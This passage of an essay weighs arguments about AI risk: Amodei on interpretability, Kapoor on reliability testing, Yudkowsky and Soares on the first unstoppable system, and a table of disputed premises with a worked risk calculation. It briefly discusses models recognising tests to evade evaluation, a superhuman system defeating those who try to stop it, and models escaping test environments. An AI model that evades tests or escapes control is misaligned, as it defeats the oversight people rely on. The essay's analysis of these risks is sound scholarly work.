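Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that developers need to see inside their models before the models become much more powerful. In *The urgency of interpretability* (2025), he warns that models' abilities are improving faster than the research that could explain them. He calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" (quoted in Reece, 2025).

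Doctors adopted anaesthesia and lithium without understanding how they worked, which is hard to reconcile with a literal claim that our poor understanding of AI is unprecedented. But chemists did not design lithium, and masons and boilermakers chose every part of what they built. It may well be unprecedented for engineers to build something so complex, with so many uses, while understanding so little of how it works.

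In VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, Kapoor calls it a fallacy that people cannot use or regulate a system responsibly without fully understanding it, and replies that what matters is whether it performs reliably in real conditions. This is right about most technologies. However, the argument depends on people being able to find out how a system performs in those conditions, and a model that recognises tests can make this difficult. Interpretability might then provide evidence that no test of behaviour could.

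Amodei hopes for a tool that, like a medical scan, would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Even a partial version could be valuable, since doctors can find a tumour on a scan without a complete theory of the brain. A partial version would be one more empirical safeguard, and researchers would have to check its readings against known cases. *The Urgency of Interpretability by Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a podcast episode on his essay, quotes him as "very concerned" about deploying systems equal to a "country of geniuses" without better interpretability. According to the episode, he expected such systems as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic has since kept releasing stronger models, while its interpretability team has turned to more immediate safety work.

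### When there is no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that trial and error ends with the first failure of a superhuman system, because a system capable of defeating everyone who tried to stop it would leave nobody to learn from the failure. They accept that engineers can learn from the mistakes of weaker systems. But methods designed and tested on those systems would have to work the first time on the superhuman one.

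The argument holds even if models improve gradually, because one of them will still be the first that people cannot stop. The historical record is little comfort, because a failure that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it. Nuclear regulators faced a smaller version of this problem with large reactors.

It does require that developers build such a system, that its aims conflict with human survival, and that other defences fail. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research might show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Astronomers could measure the asteroid's path before it arrived, but Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that no observation of a weaker AI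 system can be as decisive.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a wider group who expect AI to automate AI research within a few years and to transform the world very soon afterwards. If they are right about the speed, society will not have the decades to adjust that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, even if the first serious failure is survivable.

### Which premise each pair disputes

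| Pair | Premise in dispute | What they disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI | AI can meet the conditions | Whether protection should come mainly from outside the model or also from repeated improvement of the model |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, Amodei | Which conditions the safeguards need | Whether powerful AI requires some understanding of its inner workings |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, Yudkowsky and Soares | AI can meet the conditions | Whether institutions will keep errors small enough to survive |
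| OpenAI, Amodei | AI can meet the conditions | Whether use and testing teach enough without a reliable view inside |
| OpenAI, Yudkowsky and Soares | AI can meet the conditions | Whether lessons from weaker systems apply to the first one that people cannot stop |
| Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares | AI can meet the conditions | Whether interpretability can arrive in time and be good enough |

Most of these disputes are about AI itself, so more evidence about boilers or lithium would not settle them. A clean record over the first few AI releases would not settle them either, because such a record is likely whether the risk is falling or rising. Suppose the first of a series of releases has a 1 per cent chance of causing an unrecoverable catastrophe. If developers learn fast enough to halve the risk with each new release, the total risk over six releases is about 2 per cent. If growing abilities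 double it each time, the total is about 51 per cent. After three releases, the chance of no catastrophe is 98 per cent in the first case and 93 per cent in the second.

Survivable failures would show sooner whether developers are learning fast enough. If they are, each new model should break out of its test environment less often, and do less damage when it does, even as its abilities grow. Outsiders can check this only if developers report such failures even when nobody is hurt.
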